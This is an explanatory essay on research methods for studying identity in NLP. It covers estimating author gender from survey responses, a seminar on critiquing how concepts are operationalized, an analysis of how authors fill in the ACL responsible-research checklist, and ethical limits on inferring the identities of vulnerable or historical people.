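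Suppose 800 of a conference's 1,000 authors answer, and 240 of them (30%) are women. Among all authors, the share could be anything from 24%, if none of the other 200 is a woman, to 44%, if they all are. The organisers could narrow this range by contacting a random 50 of the 200. If all 50 reply and 20 are women, the best estimate for the whole conference is 32%.

An outside researcher is in a weaker position because she may have to email the authors, and most may not reply, as Lockhart and colleagues found. She might then use software to infer gender from names, and use the replies she does get to measure its errors. But she would have to assume that the software gets gender wrong about as often for people who didn't reply as for those who did. She can avoid these problems if the organisers are willing to add one question to a form.

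### Teaching people to judge

A researcher who knows these questions still needs judgement to apply them well. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a seminar that teaches this judgement to students of computer science and computational linguistics, who learn to examine how researchers define a concept and then measure it.

For each concept, the class reads a critical paper and three NLP papers that use the concept. Before the discussion, each student writes three to five points that connect or criticise the papers. Two students then lead the session, and part of their grade depends on giving everyone a chance to speak. The readings on gender include Larson's guidelines.

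Gautam's sample session was about names. It used a critical paper by Gautam and colleagues, and the suggested NLP papers cover gender in the news, mistranslated names and language models' biases about first names. It helps to ask whether each paper is about names or people. The news project infers the gender of real people, while the other two papers test systems, so the same criticism doesn't apply equally to all three.

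Students can also write a report in which they redesign one of the studies to answer the criticism. This is probably the most valuable assignment, because proposing a better measure is much harder than finding fault with an existing one.

At first, some students only summarised the papers. Gautam reports that feedback and examples helped, and that by the end some students were raising points from research outside the course. That is encouraging, but it is a teacher's impression, and Gautam didn't check whether the students later designed better studies. The course also needs a small class, and Gautam can't be sure that students write their own criticism instead of getting it from a language model.

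### Do checklists improve research?

Conferences have tried to make researchers reflect by requiring them to answer questions. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a statement of each paper's broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the organisers then replaced the separate section with a checklist on responsible research, partly because authors wanted more guidance.

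NLP has a similar checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined how authors filled it in for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major conference. In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. The body of the paper reports contradictory answers in 281 of 1,809 checklists, or 15.5%, although its abstract gives 6%. In a typical contradiction, authors said they had used no data or software, then said they had documented it.

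Some of these figures may make authors look more careless than they were. A paper on grammar might carry no serious risk, and a short explanation can be enough, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. But the contradictions are hard to excuse. The researchers recommend a minimum length for explanations and a form that blocks contradictory answers. The form would give cleaner data, but a minimum length might only make weak explanations longer.

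Jinnath and Zhao also describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. This doesn't show that the checklist improved the work, because careful researchers may have had more to report. The link with acceptance does give authors a reason to tick "yes", and some gave the same answer to every question. Larson had warned against treating ethics as "a checklist at the beginning or end" of a study.

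The 23 questions on the EMNLP checklist cover matters such as limitations, licences, computing power and annotator pay, which come up after the researcher has chosen a method. None is about why the researcher used NLP or whether a simpler method would have worked. A researcher could therefore answer all of them thoroughly even if a survey would have suited the study better.

Nobody seems to have tested whether questions like Baumer and Silberman's lead researchers to choose better methods. A funder could test this by asking a random half of its applicants to work through the six steps before designing their studies, then having experts judge how well each method fits its question, without knowing who had used the steps. Until someone does this, the case for the steps rests on the mistakes they might have prevented, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

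### Time, money and access

The procedure often leads to asking people, which can take longer than a student with a laptop would need to classify a million posts. For *Beyond the Binary*, two researchers took from July to December 2024 to hold 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. Kayla Nelson and colleagues paid their 12 participants only $20 each, but one researcher transcribed almost ten hours of interview recordings.

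Brooks acknowledges that qualitative methods take a lot of time and resources, and suggests automating some steps so that analysts can concentrate on interpretation. If the researcher still can't do enough interviews, she can ask a narrower question, such as how nonbinary staff in one hospital decide whether to share their pronouns.

The procedure may identify a best method that the researcher can't use, and lack of access can be a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Conference organisers can question every author, and a company can test its own moderation system on the posts it removed. Outsiders need their cooperation to do either, and a company has little reason to help someone who may embarrass it.

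### When nobody can ask

Researchers cannot ask people who have died about their identity. A historian who wants to know how many authors at a 1965 conference were women could look for biographies and obituaries, but for authors who have neither, she might have only names. She could then report how many authors had names that readers at the time would probably have taken for women's. This is a different claim from how many authors were women, and it is easier to defend.

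Gautam and colleagues warn that it is reductive to apply present-day Western identities to people in the past without acknowledging the difference in context. If a woman in 1890 wrote that she shared her life with a female "companion", a historian can report the word and how others used it, but can't find out whether the woman would have called herself a lesbian today. Gautam and colleagues also quote advice from 1981 that inferences from names should be about the groups of people who gave them, not the people who bear them. A register of births could therefore show how parents' choices of names changed, even if it shows little about how the children later saw themselves.

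Some living people can't be reached because they have deleted their accounts, have no internet access or don't trust researchers. A study of those who can be reached can still be useful if the researchers state who is missing. Filling the gap with a model's predictions would be a mistake.

The hardest cases involve people who would be in danger if anyone identified them. Suppose a researcher wants to study gay men in a country where the police arrest them. A list of interviewees could lead the police to their homes. A classifier that finds gay men from their posts could be worse, since the police could use it on people who never took part in the study. The third and sixth steps both count against these methods, and the danger of asking people questions does not justify inferring their answers.

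She might work with an organisation that the men already trust, without collecting names or contact details. She could also use accounts that men have published after leaving the country, though their experiences may differ from those of men who stayed. If neither is safe or informative enough, she should leave the question unanswered.
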